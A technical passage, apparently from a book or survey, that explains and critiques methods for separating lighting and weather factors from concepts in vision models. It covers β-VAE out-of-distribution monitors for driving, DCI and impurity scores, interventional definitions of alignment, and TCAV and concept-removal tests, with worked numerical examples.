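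In *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) divide a representation into a lighting part, a content part and a joint part. They rendered a virtual house from 102,197 camera positions, each under ten kinds of lighting. Training makes the content parts of two pictures more similar if the pictures show nearly the same view in different light. It makes the lighting parts more similar if the pictures have the same lighting, even if they show different rooms. The joint part, trained on both objectives, is meant to capture effects such as shadows and reflections, which depend on both the objects and the light.

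Zhu and colleagues report that their method consistently improves object recognition and detection over ordinary training of the same kind. This suggests that keeping lighting information need not harm recognition, but it doesn't show that the content part is free of lighting information.

### The β-VAE objective

Many condition monitors use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. For each number, called a latent variable, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The network draws a value from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance, and the decoder uses the drawn values to rebuild the picture. A β-VAE is trained to maximise

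$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution for picture $x$, and $p(x\mid z)$ is the probability the decoder gives to the original picture after receiving $z$. The first term therefore rewards accurate rebuilding. In the second term, $p(z)$ is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard Gaussian for each variable. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the reference. For one variable, it equals

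$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\ln\sigma^2-1\right).$$

If the encoder gives a variable $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for every picture, the variable incurs no penalty and carries no information. If it gives the more precise $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$ for a picture, the penalty is 3.8. The loss multiplies this penalty by $\beta$, which is 1 in an ordinary VAE. With $\beta=1.4$, the penalty rises to 5.3, so training keeps these values only if they reduce the reconstruction error by more than that. If $\beta$ is too large, the latent variables stop carrying useful information.

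Because of the rotation problem described earlier, the Gaussian reference distribution can't separate factors on its own. The preference for certain axes comes from the noise, which the encoder can set for each variable but can't correlate between variables. Let $h_i$ be the sum of squared pixel changes when variable $i$ changes by one unit. For a linear decoder and squared-error rebuilding, the best noise level is $\sigma_i^2=\beta/(h_i+\beta)$, and the total cost due to noise is

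$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i \ln\left(1+\frac{h_i}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose darkness has $h=99$, the shape of the outline has $h=3$, and the two change the picture in orthogonal ways. With $\beta=1$ and a separate variable for each factor, the loss is $\tfrac12(\ln 100+\ln 4)=3.0$. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives both variables $h=51$ and raises the loss to $\ln 52=3.95$, so training favors the separate axes. If both factors had $h=51$, rotating the axes wouldn't change the loss, so training wouldn't favor the separate axes. If the factors don't change the picture orthogonally, as with darkness and distance, the axes with the lowest loss mix them. This helps explain why Locatello and colleagues found such methods unreliable.

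### Matching latent variables to rain and brightness

*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) uses a β-VAE to monitor a network that steers a simulated car. The steering network worked well at the rain levels it had trained on, but in heavier rain it steered the car into a wall. The monitor had to detect unfamiliar pictures and identify whether rain or brightness made them unfamiliar.

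They generated 6,000 training pictures in CARLA, a driving simulator, with rain and brightness each between 0 and 50% of the simulator's range. To match latent variables to conditions, they grouped scenes that differed mainly in rain and, separately, scenes that differed mainly in brightness. For each variable, they calculated the divergence from the standard Gaussian in every picture and how much it changed on average between successive pictures. They chose the variable whose average change varied most across the rain scenes as the rain variable, and chose the brightness variable in the same way. The table shows this variation for three of the 30 variables.

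| Latent variable | Rain scenes | Brightness scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (chosen for rain) | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 25 (chosen for brightness) | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rain variable responds almost as much to brightness as to rain. Ramakrishna and colleagues also scored separation from 0 to 1, based on how much more information the best variable carries about a factor than the second-best one. They chose $\beta=1.4$ because it gave the highest score they found, but that score was only 0.0018. They call the latent space "partially disentangled", which seems to overstate the separation.

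While the car drives, the monitor compares each picture's divergence with those of 2,000 pictures kept for calibration. For example, if 40 of them diverge at least as much, the picture gets a value of 0.02. Persistently low values over about 20 pictures trigger an alarm. In the test scenes, heavier rain set off only the rain alarm, stronger brightness set off only the brightness alarm, and increasing both set off both. On an unfamiliar road, the general alarm went off, but in the plotted example neither specific alarm did.

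The general detector had an F1 score of 97%, compared with 96% for a network with $\beta=1$ and the same number of variables. On scenes in which only rain or only brightness changed, the lower of the two scores was 96% with the tuned $\beta$ and 63% with $\beta=1$. Tuning $\beta$ therefore seems to have helped the monitor notice both conditions, even though it barely separated them. On the unfamiliar road, the reported precision in ruling out rain and brightness as the cause was only 46%. The paper's formulas for precision and recall are swapped, so it isn't clear which of the two this figure represents.

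The alarms went off after about 12 pictures, or just under a second. The simulated car moved at half a metre per second, but a car at 50 km/h would travel about 13 metres in that time. Ramakrishna and colleagues also tried the method on real photographs from the nuImages dataset, but only to detect missing traffic or pedestrians, so their evidence on rain and brightness comes entirely from simulation.

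The β-VAE's latent space is separate from that of the network it monitors. An alarm therefore shows that a picture is unusual for the β-VAE, but not whether the other network's representation has changed. A sign classifier could already be confusing signs at dusk without the monitor raising an alarm.

### Assigning the variables before training

*Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022) reserved variable 3 for rain and variable 6 for the city before training. The training set was 3,000 CARLA pictures in four groups, one for each combination of rain level (low or moderate) and city (one of two).

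Training compares pairs of groups that differ in only one factor. If only the rain differs, one part of the loss pushes the distributions of variable 3 apart and another keeps the other 29 variables the same. Training requires a group label for each picture, but not the exact rain intensity. This is a form of weak supervision because the labels don't fully describe each picture.

The next table compares the method with the approach of Ramakrishna and colleagues, retuned on the new data. It shows the mutual information between a factor and a latent variable. Each factor took two equally common values in training, so the maximum is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

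| Method and factor | Most informative variable | Second most informative |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned variables, rain | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Assigned variables, city | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Earlier approach, rain | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Earlier approach, city | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Only the new method has one clearly dominant variable for each factor, though its variable 3 carries only about half the available information about rain. The new method detected unfamiliar rain levels with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.70 for the earlier approach, and an unfamiliar city with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.25. Because 0.25 is below 0.5, the earlier monitor tended to rate the new city as more familiar than the old ones. The experiment covers only two factors in simulated pictures, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with ten conditions that change together.

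The rain test also shows why unfamiliar conditions can be inside the ODD. Training included only low and moderate rain, so both heavy rain and dry weather counted as unfamiliar. An alarm in dry weather would be correct by that definition, but a nuisance if the ODD included dry roads. Conversely, the training data can include conditions that the ODD excludes.

A monitor must also run quickly on the car's computer. In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) train a smaller encoder to imitate a larger one. Extra constraints make the assigned variables respond to their factors as they did in the larger encoder and prevent the other variables from responding more. The paper reports that the small encoder preserved detection performance on CARLA pictures when run on a Jetson Nano, a small onboard computer.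 It also states that complete separation is impossible in practice because some factors are unknown.

### Pictures that fit several kinds of weather

An ODD might limit fog density or the height of the sun, so a monitor needs readings in physical units. In *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024) argue that a single value for each quantity can mislead. They show two CARLA pictures that look almost identical despite very different weather settings in the simulator. A picture made with the average of those settings looks different from both pictures. A network trained to predict average settings could therefore output weather settings that don't match the picture.

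Their method instead predicts a joint probability distribution over cloudiness, fog density, rain, sun height, wind and water on the ground. It uses a normalising flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, into a complicated one. The inputs are activations from a frozen image network, so the weather information was already in them, though not necessarily in separate units. If a picture fits either light fog or heavy cloud, the distribution can have two peaks.

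Halin and colleagues trained nine versions on up to 500,000 pictures. All were overconfident, meaning their predicted ranges contained the true weather less often than they should have. The best-calibrated version used only 50,000 training pictures. Overconfidence is dangerous in a monitor because the monitor may rule out fog that is present.

To test whether the current weather lies within the ODD, they average the distributions predicted for a set of pictures. They then try to reproduce this average as a mixture of three distributions $\hat P_1$, $\hat P_2$ and $\hat P_3$ for weather in which the system is already known to be safe:

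$$\hat P \approx \lambda_1\hat P_1+\lambda_2\hat P_2+\lambda_3\hat P_3, \qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,\quad \lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3=1.$$

A large remaining difference indicates that the weather is outside the ODD. In 330 simulated tests, the method recovered the correct weights when all the weather was inside the ODD, and the remaining difference showed when weather from outside had been added. But the pictures used for the current weather seem to be the same ones that defined the three known distributions. If so, recovering the weights is almost guaranteed, and a stronger test would use new pictures of the same kinds of weather.

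### Body parts near and far

The other goal is for concepts to stay the same when conditions change. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) tested this for size, which depends on the distance to the camera. The study looked for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in the activations of two classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and an object detector, Mask R-CNN. For each body part, Schwalbe fitted a direction that predicts where in the picture the part appears.

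The pictures came from MS COCO, where annotators had marked people's joints. Schwalbe estimated each person's height in the picture from the distances between joints and sorted people into far, middle and close. Within each category, the largest people were less than twice the height of the smallest. If a network represented small and large hands differently, a direction fitted only to distant people should find distant hands better than one fitted to all sizes.

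In AlexNet and VGG16, directions fitted to one size category were about as good as the general direction, and sometimes worse, even on people of that size. In the best-performing layers, their cosine similarity to the general direction was above 0.7, and the directions for distant people differed most. Schwalbe concludes that the representations are mostly invariant to size.

The evidence supports a largely shared representation more than strict invariance. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which allows substantial differences. The size categories also contained different people, so pose and background may have varied along with size. A stable direction also doesn't guarantee a stable score. If a nearby octagon gives an activation of 1 along its concept direction and a distant one gives 0.4 along the same direction, the cosine is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 misses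 the distant octagon.

### One sign under a grid of conditions

An engineer can measure both invariance and readability more directly by keeping the sign fixed and changing the conditions. The engineer photographs or renders one sign from the same position under every condition in a grid, records each concept score, and repeats this with other signs, including some that lack the concept. To test size, the engineer moves the camera and keeps everything else the same.

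Rendering makes the grid easy to fill, but uniformly darkening a noon picture doesn't produce a realistic night scene, because it doesn't add local light sources such as headlights (*AutoWeather4D*, 2026). Existing datasets can help fill parts of the grid. DriveWeather, from *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025), has aligned pairs of driving pictures for seven conditions, such as dense fog and glare, at five levels of severity.

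*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes real recordings of four routes under three kinds of weather and three lighting conditions, plus one extra recording in good light. Weather and lighting count as separate conditions, so there are 25 scenarios in total. Recording every combination of route, weather and lighting would take 36 scenarios, not counting the extra one. An engineer who needs fog at night would have to check whether any recording contains it.

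Here is a small made-up grid with two signs and three conditions. *Low light* is the reading for the monitor.

| Score | Sign | Noon | Dusk | Fog by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *octagonal* | Stop | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| *octagonal* | Speed limit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *red* | Stop | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *red* | Speed limit | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *low light* | Stop | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| *low light* | Speed limit | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

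Each score $y_{sc}$, for sign $s$ under condition $c$, is a sum of four parts:

$$y_{sc}=m+a_s+b_c+r_{sc}.$$

The number $m$ is the average of all the values for that score. The sign effect $a_s$ is the sign's average minus $m$, and the condition effect $b_c$ is the condition's average minus $m$. The remainder $r_{sc}$ is the interaction, which shows whether a condition affects some signs more than others. Because every sign appears equally often under every condition, the total variance is the average of $a_s^2$ plus the average of $b_c^2$ plus the average of $r_{sc}^2$.

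For *octagonal*, $m$ is 0.5 and the score averages 0.8 for one sign and 0.2 for the other, so the variance due to the sign is $0.3^2=0.09$. Its averages under the three conditions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so the variance due to the condition is $(0.1^2+0^2+0.1^2)/3\approx0.007$. The interaction also contributes about 0.007. The same calculation for the other scores gives the following shares.

| Score | Sign | Condition | Interaction |
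|---|---|---|---|
| *octagonal* | 87% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| *red* | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| *low light* | 7% | 93% | 0% |

A concept score should have a large sign share, and a monitor reading should have a large condition share. *Octagonal* and *low light* do well by this standard, but *red* does badly. The shares depend on which signs are in the grid. Both signs here contain red, so the *red* score differs little between them. Adding a blue sign with *red* scores of 0.3, 0 and 0 would lower the condition share from 67% to 24%, even though the conditions would change the score by exactly as much as before. The engineer should therefore report the size of the condition effect as well as its share.

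The classifier can also fail seriously even when the condition share is small. If the head requires an *octagonal* score of at least 0.7, it misses the stop sign in fog, even though the sign accounts for 87% of the variance. The lowest score for each sign is therefore worth reporting too. With only one picture per cell, the interaction also includes random variation, such as camera noise, which the engineer can estimate separately by using several pictures per cell.

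The grid can also show which readings the monitor needs. Fog lowers the stop sign's *octagonal* score more than dusk does, but it barely changes the *low light* reading. An alarm based on *low light* alone would go off at dusk, when the head still recognises the stop sign, and stay silent in fog, when it doesn't. The monitor needs a separate fog reading, with an alarm that goes off before the *octagonal* score falls below 0.7.

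## Measuring the separation and testing whether the classifier uses it

The grid of conditions shows how much the *octagonal* score changes between noon and dusk. It doesn't show whether the score also reflects colour or lettering, or whether the head uses the score. Engineers measure the mixing with separation scores, and they test whether the classifier uses a concept by changing that concept and checking the predicted class. They need both results, because a classifier can represent a concept separately without using it. The coherence scores for dictionary units don't require labels, but measuring whether a classifier separates or uses a named concept requires labelled pictures or a way to change the concept.

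### Three scores from a table of importances

Eastwood and Williams proposed the DCI scores, named for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, in 2018. To compute them, an engineer trains one predictor per factor to predict that factor from all the units of the representation, and records how important each unit is to the prediction. In a linear predictor, this importance can be the absolute value of the unit's weight. The importance of unit $i$ for factor $j$ is entered in a table as $R_{ij}$.

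The disentanglement score of a unit measures how far its importance is concentrated on one factor. With $K$ factors, it is

$$D_i = 1+\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij}\log_K p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{R_{i1}+\dots+R_{iK}},$$

where a share of 0 contributes nothing to the sum. The score is 1 if the unit matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of units as the base of the logarithm. It is 1 if a single unit carries all of a factor's importance. Here is a made-up representation with three units.

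| | *red* | *octagonal* | *low light* | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Unit 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1 | |

For unit 1, the sum is $0.9\log_3 0.9+0.1\log_3 0.1 = -0.30$, which gives 0.70. The overall disentanglement score weights each unit by its share of the total importance. The three rows have equal totals, so the score is the plain mean, 0.69. This mean doesn't show that *low light* is perfectly separate while *red* and *octagonal* share a unit. An engineer with a requirement about red octagons should look at the first two rows.

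Informativeness is the accuracy (or error) of the predictors. It matters because the other two scores use only shares. If a unit barely helps to predict *red* and doesn't help with anything else, its disentanglement is 1.

### Concepts that go together in the world

The importances depend on the pictures as well as on the network. Suppose one unit responds only to *red* and another only to *octagonal*. Each unit's value is 1 when its concept is present and −1 when it is absent, plus independent noise with variance 0.25. If the two concepts are uncorrelated in the pictures, the best linear predictor of *red* gives the *red* unit a weight of 0.8 and the *octagonal* unit a weight of 0, and both units have a disentanglement score of 1.

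If the concepts have a correlation of 0.8, the best weights for predicting *red* become 0.66 and 0.22, because a reading of *octagonal* helps whenever the *red* unit is noisy. The shares are then about 0.75 and 0.25, and the disentanglement score of both units drops to 0.19, even though the network is the same. An engineer who compared two classifiers on differently collected pictures could easily choose the wrong one.

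Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, 2023) criticise DCI and similar scores for treating any dependence between concepts as a defect. They point out that the attribute labels in the standard collection of bird photographs are highly correlated, so faithful concept scores would be too.

They also show that these scores can miss severe mixing. They generated 3,000 combinations of five mildly correlated yes-or-no concepts and represented each combination in two ways, both using five values, one per concept. In the pure version, a value was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slots and used the choice of slot to encode the other four concepts. For example, a value might fall in the seventh slot because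 the sign is red and has a number but isn't octagonal. Anyone who knows the code can recover all five concepts from any one value.

The DCI disentanglement score fell only from 99.99% to 99.50%, and three other standard scores didn't change significantly. DCI doesn't detect the hidden code because each concept's own score predicts that concept perfectly, so the predictor doesn't need the other scores. A head trained to predict the class could still learn to use the code, as in the earlier example where the *red* score also indicated fog.

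### Subtracting the dependence among the labels

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose comparing the learned scores with the true labels. For every pair of concepts, a small network tries to predict concept $j$ from the score for concept $i$, and its AUC goes into a table $\hat A$. A second table $A$ contains the AUCs when the network receives the true label of concept $i$ instead. The oracle impurity score for $k$ concepts is

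$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\hat A_{ij}-A_{ij}\big)^2}.$$

This measure is 0 if each score predicts the other concepts exactly as well as the true label does, and it can't exceed 1. In the experiment with the hidden code, it was 4.7% for the pure scores and 22.6% for the impure ones.

Suppose *red* and *octagonal* have a correlation of 0.8 and each is present in half the pictures. Knowing whether a sign is red then predicts *octagonal* with an AUC of 0.9, so a *red* score with no extra information about shape should also reach 0.9, and the OIS is 0. If each score also encodes the other concept, the AUC rises to 1 and the OIS is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}=0.14$. With uncorrelated concepts, the same leakage would raise the AUC from 0.5 to 1 and give an OIS of 0.71. The subtraction therefore keeps the OIS from counting the correlation between concepts as leakage, but real leakage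 is hard to detect when the concepts are strongly correlated in the test pictures. If octagons and the word STOP always occur together, the OIS can't detect a mix-up between them.

A high OIS can mean that a score contains too much information or too little, because the formula squares the differences. For example, a *red* score that is too noisy to predict *red* also raises the OIS. The engineer can tell the cases apart by comparing each entry in the table with its counterpart in $A$. A higher entry indicates extra information, and a lower one indicates missing information.

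The OIS tests one score at a time. If tiny offsets in the *red* and *number* scores have the same sign for octagons and opposite signs for other shapes, neither score alone predicts the shape, but the two together do. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues add the niche impurity score (NIS) for such cases. For each concept, they leave out every score whose correlation with that concept's label exceeds a threshold and measure how well the remaining scores predict the concept, using the AUC. They average this AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that the remaining scores predict the concepts no better than chance.

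Unlike the OIS, the NIS doesn't subtract the dependence among the labels. This probably explains why even the pure scores in the experiment had an NIS of 66%, compared with 72% for the impure ones. In the pairs of models that *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares, the NIS appeared to be anticorrelated with leakage, which it should detect. Both scores are still used, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), but the evidence for the OIS is better.

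On real networks, the two scores showed differences that accuracy did not. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two concept bottleneck models on simple drawn shapes. In one model's training data, 75% of the pictures had a background colour specific to their class. On pictures without these colours, the models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the one trained with colours was much worse at predicting the class. It also had higher impurity scores. In a comparison of several methods, concept bottlenecks were the purest, while whitened layers were at least as impure as some methods trained without concept labels.

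Impurity scores don't show whether a model predicts a concept from the part of the picture that shows it, which is where they would matter most for traffic signs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested models for this and found that the OIS and NIS indicated no impurity either in models that used the right part or in models that used other parts. Both scores only compare predictions with labels, so an *octagonal* score that actually comes from the lettering can look pure.

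### Defining separation by interventions

One way around correlated data is to ask what happens when someone changes a factor on purpose. Repainting an octagonal sign blue breaks the usual link between colour and shape, however strong it is on real roads. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, build their definition of alignment on such interventions. If $u_i$ is the factor that a unit should represent, the unit's activation must have the form

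$$z_j = \mu_j(u_i,\varepsilon_j),$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is independent noise. There are two conditions:

- While $u_i$ stays fixed, forcing any other factor to a new value must not change $z_j$.
- As $u_i$ increases, the average of $z_j$ must either always rise or always fall.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second is a separate requirement, because a perfectly disentangled unit can still be hard to interpret. For example, a unit might respond only to a sign's distance, with an activation of 0.2 at 10 metres, 0.9 at 20 and 0.4 at 30. An engineer who sees the activation rise can't tell whether the sign has moved closer or further away.

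The noisy units for *red* and *octagonal* pass this test whatever the correlation, since repainting a sign changes only one of them. One can measure violations by fixing the concept, changing everything else, and recording the activation's worst-case shift from its average. In the earlier grid, the stop sign's *octagonal* score was 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 under the three conditions, so its average is 0.8 and its worst-case shift is 0.2. The speed-limit sign's score never moved, so if these two signs stand for the two values of *octagonal*, the average worst-case shift is 0.1. Leaving a condition out of the grid can only hide violations.

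The same framework defines concept leakage by comparing two ideal predictors. Someone sets the unwanted factor independently of everything else, and both predictors try to guess a label that depends only on this factor, but only one receives the concept scores. Leakage is the difference between their average log-probabilities for the correct label. In the fog example, the *red* score was 0.9 in clear air and 0.7 in fog. If half the pictures are foggy, a predictor with the score is always right about the fog and one without it can only guess, so the leakage is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, the maximum for a yes-or-no label. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned representations don't leak.

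Some factors cause others, and the representation should reflect that. Marconato and colleagues give the example of heating metal, which also changes its colour. In a driving scene, lowering the sun should change the readings for both *sun height* and *low light*, while switching off a street lamp should change only *low light*. They also allow several units to represent a group of related factors, as long as different groups are represented separately. For example, eleven units could jointly represent the shape of a sign.

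The definition specifies what separation means much more clearly than the correlational scores do, but it is harder to apply because it requires a simulator, edited pictures or a sign that someone can physically repaint. The guarantee against leakage also applies only within the range where the two conditions hold. If every training picture shows the sign in the centre, the separation may fail for a sign at the edge.

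### Inside and outside a concept's subspace

When a concept occupies a direction, or several directions that span a subspace of the latent space, an engineer can also check what is in the subspace and what remains outside it. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, use linear probes to make four measurements:

- Retention is the accuracy of predicting the concept from its own subspace.
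- A second accuracy, measured after deleting the subspace, shows how much of the concept remains elsewhere. They call it leakage, but it differs from concept leakage, so "outside accuracy" is clearer.
- Purity is the error in predicting another concept from the subspace, so higher is better. It isn't the purity that Chen and colleagues measured for whitened axes.
- Interference is the error in predicting the other concept after deleting the subspace, so lower is better.

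A subspace contains a concept well if retention is high and outside accuracy is low. Purity and interference show whether the subspace is disentangled from the other concept.

The measures were tested on BERT, a language model, and HuBERT, a speech model, but not on image classifiers. In one experiment, the concepts were the gender and profession of people described in short biographies, with 28 possible professions. The table compares two ways of finding the subspaces: logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, and LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept.

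| Subspace | Method | Retention | Outside accuracy | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 70.0% | 25.5% |
| Gender | Best case | 99.1% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7% | 63.8% | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| Profession | Best case | 74.7% | 30.0% | 46.5% | 0.9% |

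The two gender subspaces have the same retention, but after the one found by logistic regression is deleted, gender can still be read almost perfectly from the rest of the representation. BERT therefore stores gender redundantly, and neither subspace is its only location. A sign classifier could also store *red* redundantly, so finding a direction that predicts the concept well doesn't rule out a second copy elsewhere.

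Disentanglement also depends on which concept one starts from. The gender subspace looks perfectly disentangled from profession, partly because a single direction can hardly distinguish 28 professions, but the profession subspaces do contain gender. For signs, an engineer who tested only whether the *red* direction contains the eleven shapes could miss an overlap that appears in the shape subspace. Purity is meaningless without retention, because random directions scored a perfect 70.0% on purity and 25.3% on interference for gender, but only 60.3% on retention.

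Naowarat and colleagues used separate data to find the subspace, train the probes and test them. This mattered for LEACE because its guarantee that no linear probe can find the concept covers only the data used to erase it. On new speech recordings, probes still identified 29.6% of speech sounds after LEACE had removed them, compared with 7.8% for always guessing the most common sound. Larger subspaces contained more of a concept but were less pure. With data from 1,172 speakers, enlarging the subspace for speaker identity from 40 to 700 dimensions cut the accuracy of probes outside the subspace from 39.7% to 3.7%, while purity with respect to speech sounds fell from 89.0% to 13.9%. Tests on images also need separate data, though the figures may differ.

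### Regions that contain almost everything

A concept direction gives a reading for every picture, but a requirement about a region of latent space also needs a boundary. In *Capsule Lens* (2026), Tang, Saini and colleagues fit a region called a capsule to the activations of pictures that show a concept. The capsule contains all vectors whose angle to the concept's average direction is small enough and whose length lies between two limits. The limits come from the most extreme of the 50 pictures used for fitting.

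They then check two things on new pictures. Coverage is the share $\rho^+$ of pictures with the concept that fall inside the capsule. Separation is

$$\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^++\rho^-},$$

where $\rho^-$ is the share of pictures *without* the concept that fall inside. If the capsule admits both kinds of picture equally often, the separation is 0.5, which is chance level.

For 1,000 visual concepts, such as objects in photographs, average coverage was between 93% and 95% in every part of the vision and vision-language models tested, but average separation was only between 0.503 and 0.551. At a coverage of 94%, a separation of 0.503 means that about 93% of the pictures without the concept are also inside the capsule. Even at 0.551, the share is about 77%. Separation was much higher, at 0.786, for groups of related words in a language model.

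Part of the problem is that a few unusual pictures can make the capsule very wide. When Tang and colleagues excluded the most extreme fifth of the fitting pictures along each measure, separation for visual concepts rose by 0.061, but the capsules missed about a third more of the pictures they should have covered. A concept can also form several clusters. In one layer of CLIP, the pictures of *stripes* fell into two groups at different angles from the average direction, so a capsule that covers both also covers the space between them.

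Despite this result, these models may still be able to distinguish the concepts. A linear probe is fitted to pictures with and without a concept to find the direction in which they differ most, while a capsule is fitted only to pictures that contain the concept. Photographs also contain many objects, so their activations may overlap even if each object has a clear direction. Separation increased towards the last layers of several vision models. But an engineer who draws a region around examples of *octagonal* still has to count how many other signs it contains, because good coverage alone is little evidence of separation.

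### Derivatives along a concept direction

None of these scores involves the head. The simplest test of use asks whether a small step along a concept direction would raise the class score. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced this test as TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. For a picture with activations $z$, a concept direction $v$ and the head's score $f_{head,k}$ for class $k$, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

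$$S_k(z) = \nabla_z f_{head,k}(z)\cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of pictures of class $k$ whose sensitivity is positive. If a small step towards *octagonal* raises the "stop sign" score for 80 of 100 stop signs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

A high TCAV score can arise by chance. If the head is linear, its gradient is the same for every picture, so the score is either 0 or 1 for almost any direction, including a random one. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the test with directions fitted to random sets of pictures. The score also depends only on the sign of the derivative, so a tiny positive effect on every picture gives the same score of 1 as a large one. Engineers should therefore also report the average size of the derivative and compare it with the average for random directions.

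A sensitivity of 0 is also ambiguous, because derivatives describe only very small changes. Suppose the head computes the "stop sign" score as the smaller of the *red* and *octagonal* readings, and a sign has a *red* reading of 1.0 and an *octagonal* reading of 0.8. A small change in *red* has no effect on the score, so its sensitivity is 0. But setting *red* to 0 would reduce the score from 0.8 to 0.

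The direction can also contain another factor, as the earlier filter for *octagonal* contained darkness.

### Removing and inserting a concept

Larger changes avoid the problem with derivatives. To remove a concept with the direction $v$, scaled to length 1, an engineer subtracts the activations' component along it,

$$z' = z-(v\cdot z)\,v,$$

and passes $z'$ to the head. To insert a concept, the engineer adds a multiple of its direction until the reading matches that of a typical picture with the concept. If removing *octagonal* from stop signs changes their class, and inserting it into red circles makes the head answer "stop sign", the head seems to use the concept.

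This conclusion assumes that the edit changed only the concept, which may not hold when the direction comes from a probe. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that even in a setup designed to be as favourable as possible, the trained probe gave some weight to features other than the concept's own. Removing the probe's direction therefore also removes part of those features.

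For example, let the activations be (1, 1) for a stop sign, where the first unit carries only *red* and the second only *octagonal*. A probe for *red*, trained on pictures in which the two concepts often occur together, might have the direction $v=(0.8,\ 0.6)$. The component along it is 1.4, and removing it leaves

$$(1,\ 1)-1.4\cdot(0.8,\ 0.6) = (-0.12,\ 0.16).$$

The *octagonal* reading has fallen from 1 to 0.16. A head that ignores colour and answers "stop sign" when the second unit exceeds 0.5 would now change its answer, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the head uses *red*. In the timestamp experiment by Erogullari and colleagues, removing a separately fitted direction did similar damage to a real network, lowering its accuracy on clean pictures.

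Removing a concept can also fail to show that the head uses it. If the layer stores *red* twice, removing one copy may have no effect because the head can use the other.

The measures by Naowarat and colleagues can check for both errors. If removing a concept changes the class, the engineer should look at interference, because the change might come from damage to another concept. For example, removing BERT's profession subspace with LEACE raised the error in predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. If the class stays the same, outside accuracy shows whether the concept was actually gone.

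The edited activations can also be unlike anything the head received in training, so the head may change its prediction because the input is unusual, regardless of which concept was removed. Replacing the component with one from a real picture of a different sign, as in the patch experiments by Huang and Chang, keeps that component within its usual range. Another check is to remove random directions of similar strength. If this changes the class just as often, the original result is not evidence about *octagonal* in particular.

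### Editing the picture

Changing the activations or overwriting a concept score in a bottleneck tests the classifier's head but not its feature extractor. Testing how the whole classifier responds to a concept requires changing the input image.

This example uses four versions of the same photograph: the original, one with the plate changed to a circle, one with the word erased, and one with both edits. The numbers are invented. The reading comes from a direction that the engineer has named *octagonal*.

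| Plate | Lettering | *octagonal* reading | Probability of "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon | STOP | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Octagon | None | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Circle | STOP | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Circle | None | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Erasing the word lowers the reading by 0.7, whatever the shape, while changing the shape lowers it by only 0.2. The direction is misnamed, because it mainly tracks the lettering. The classifier still behaves as required, since changing the shape lowers the probability of "stop sign" by 0.81 on average, compared with 0.16 for erasing the word.

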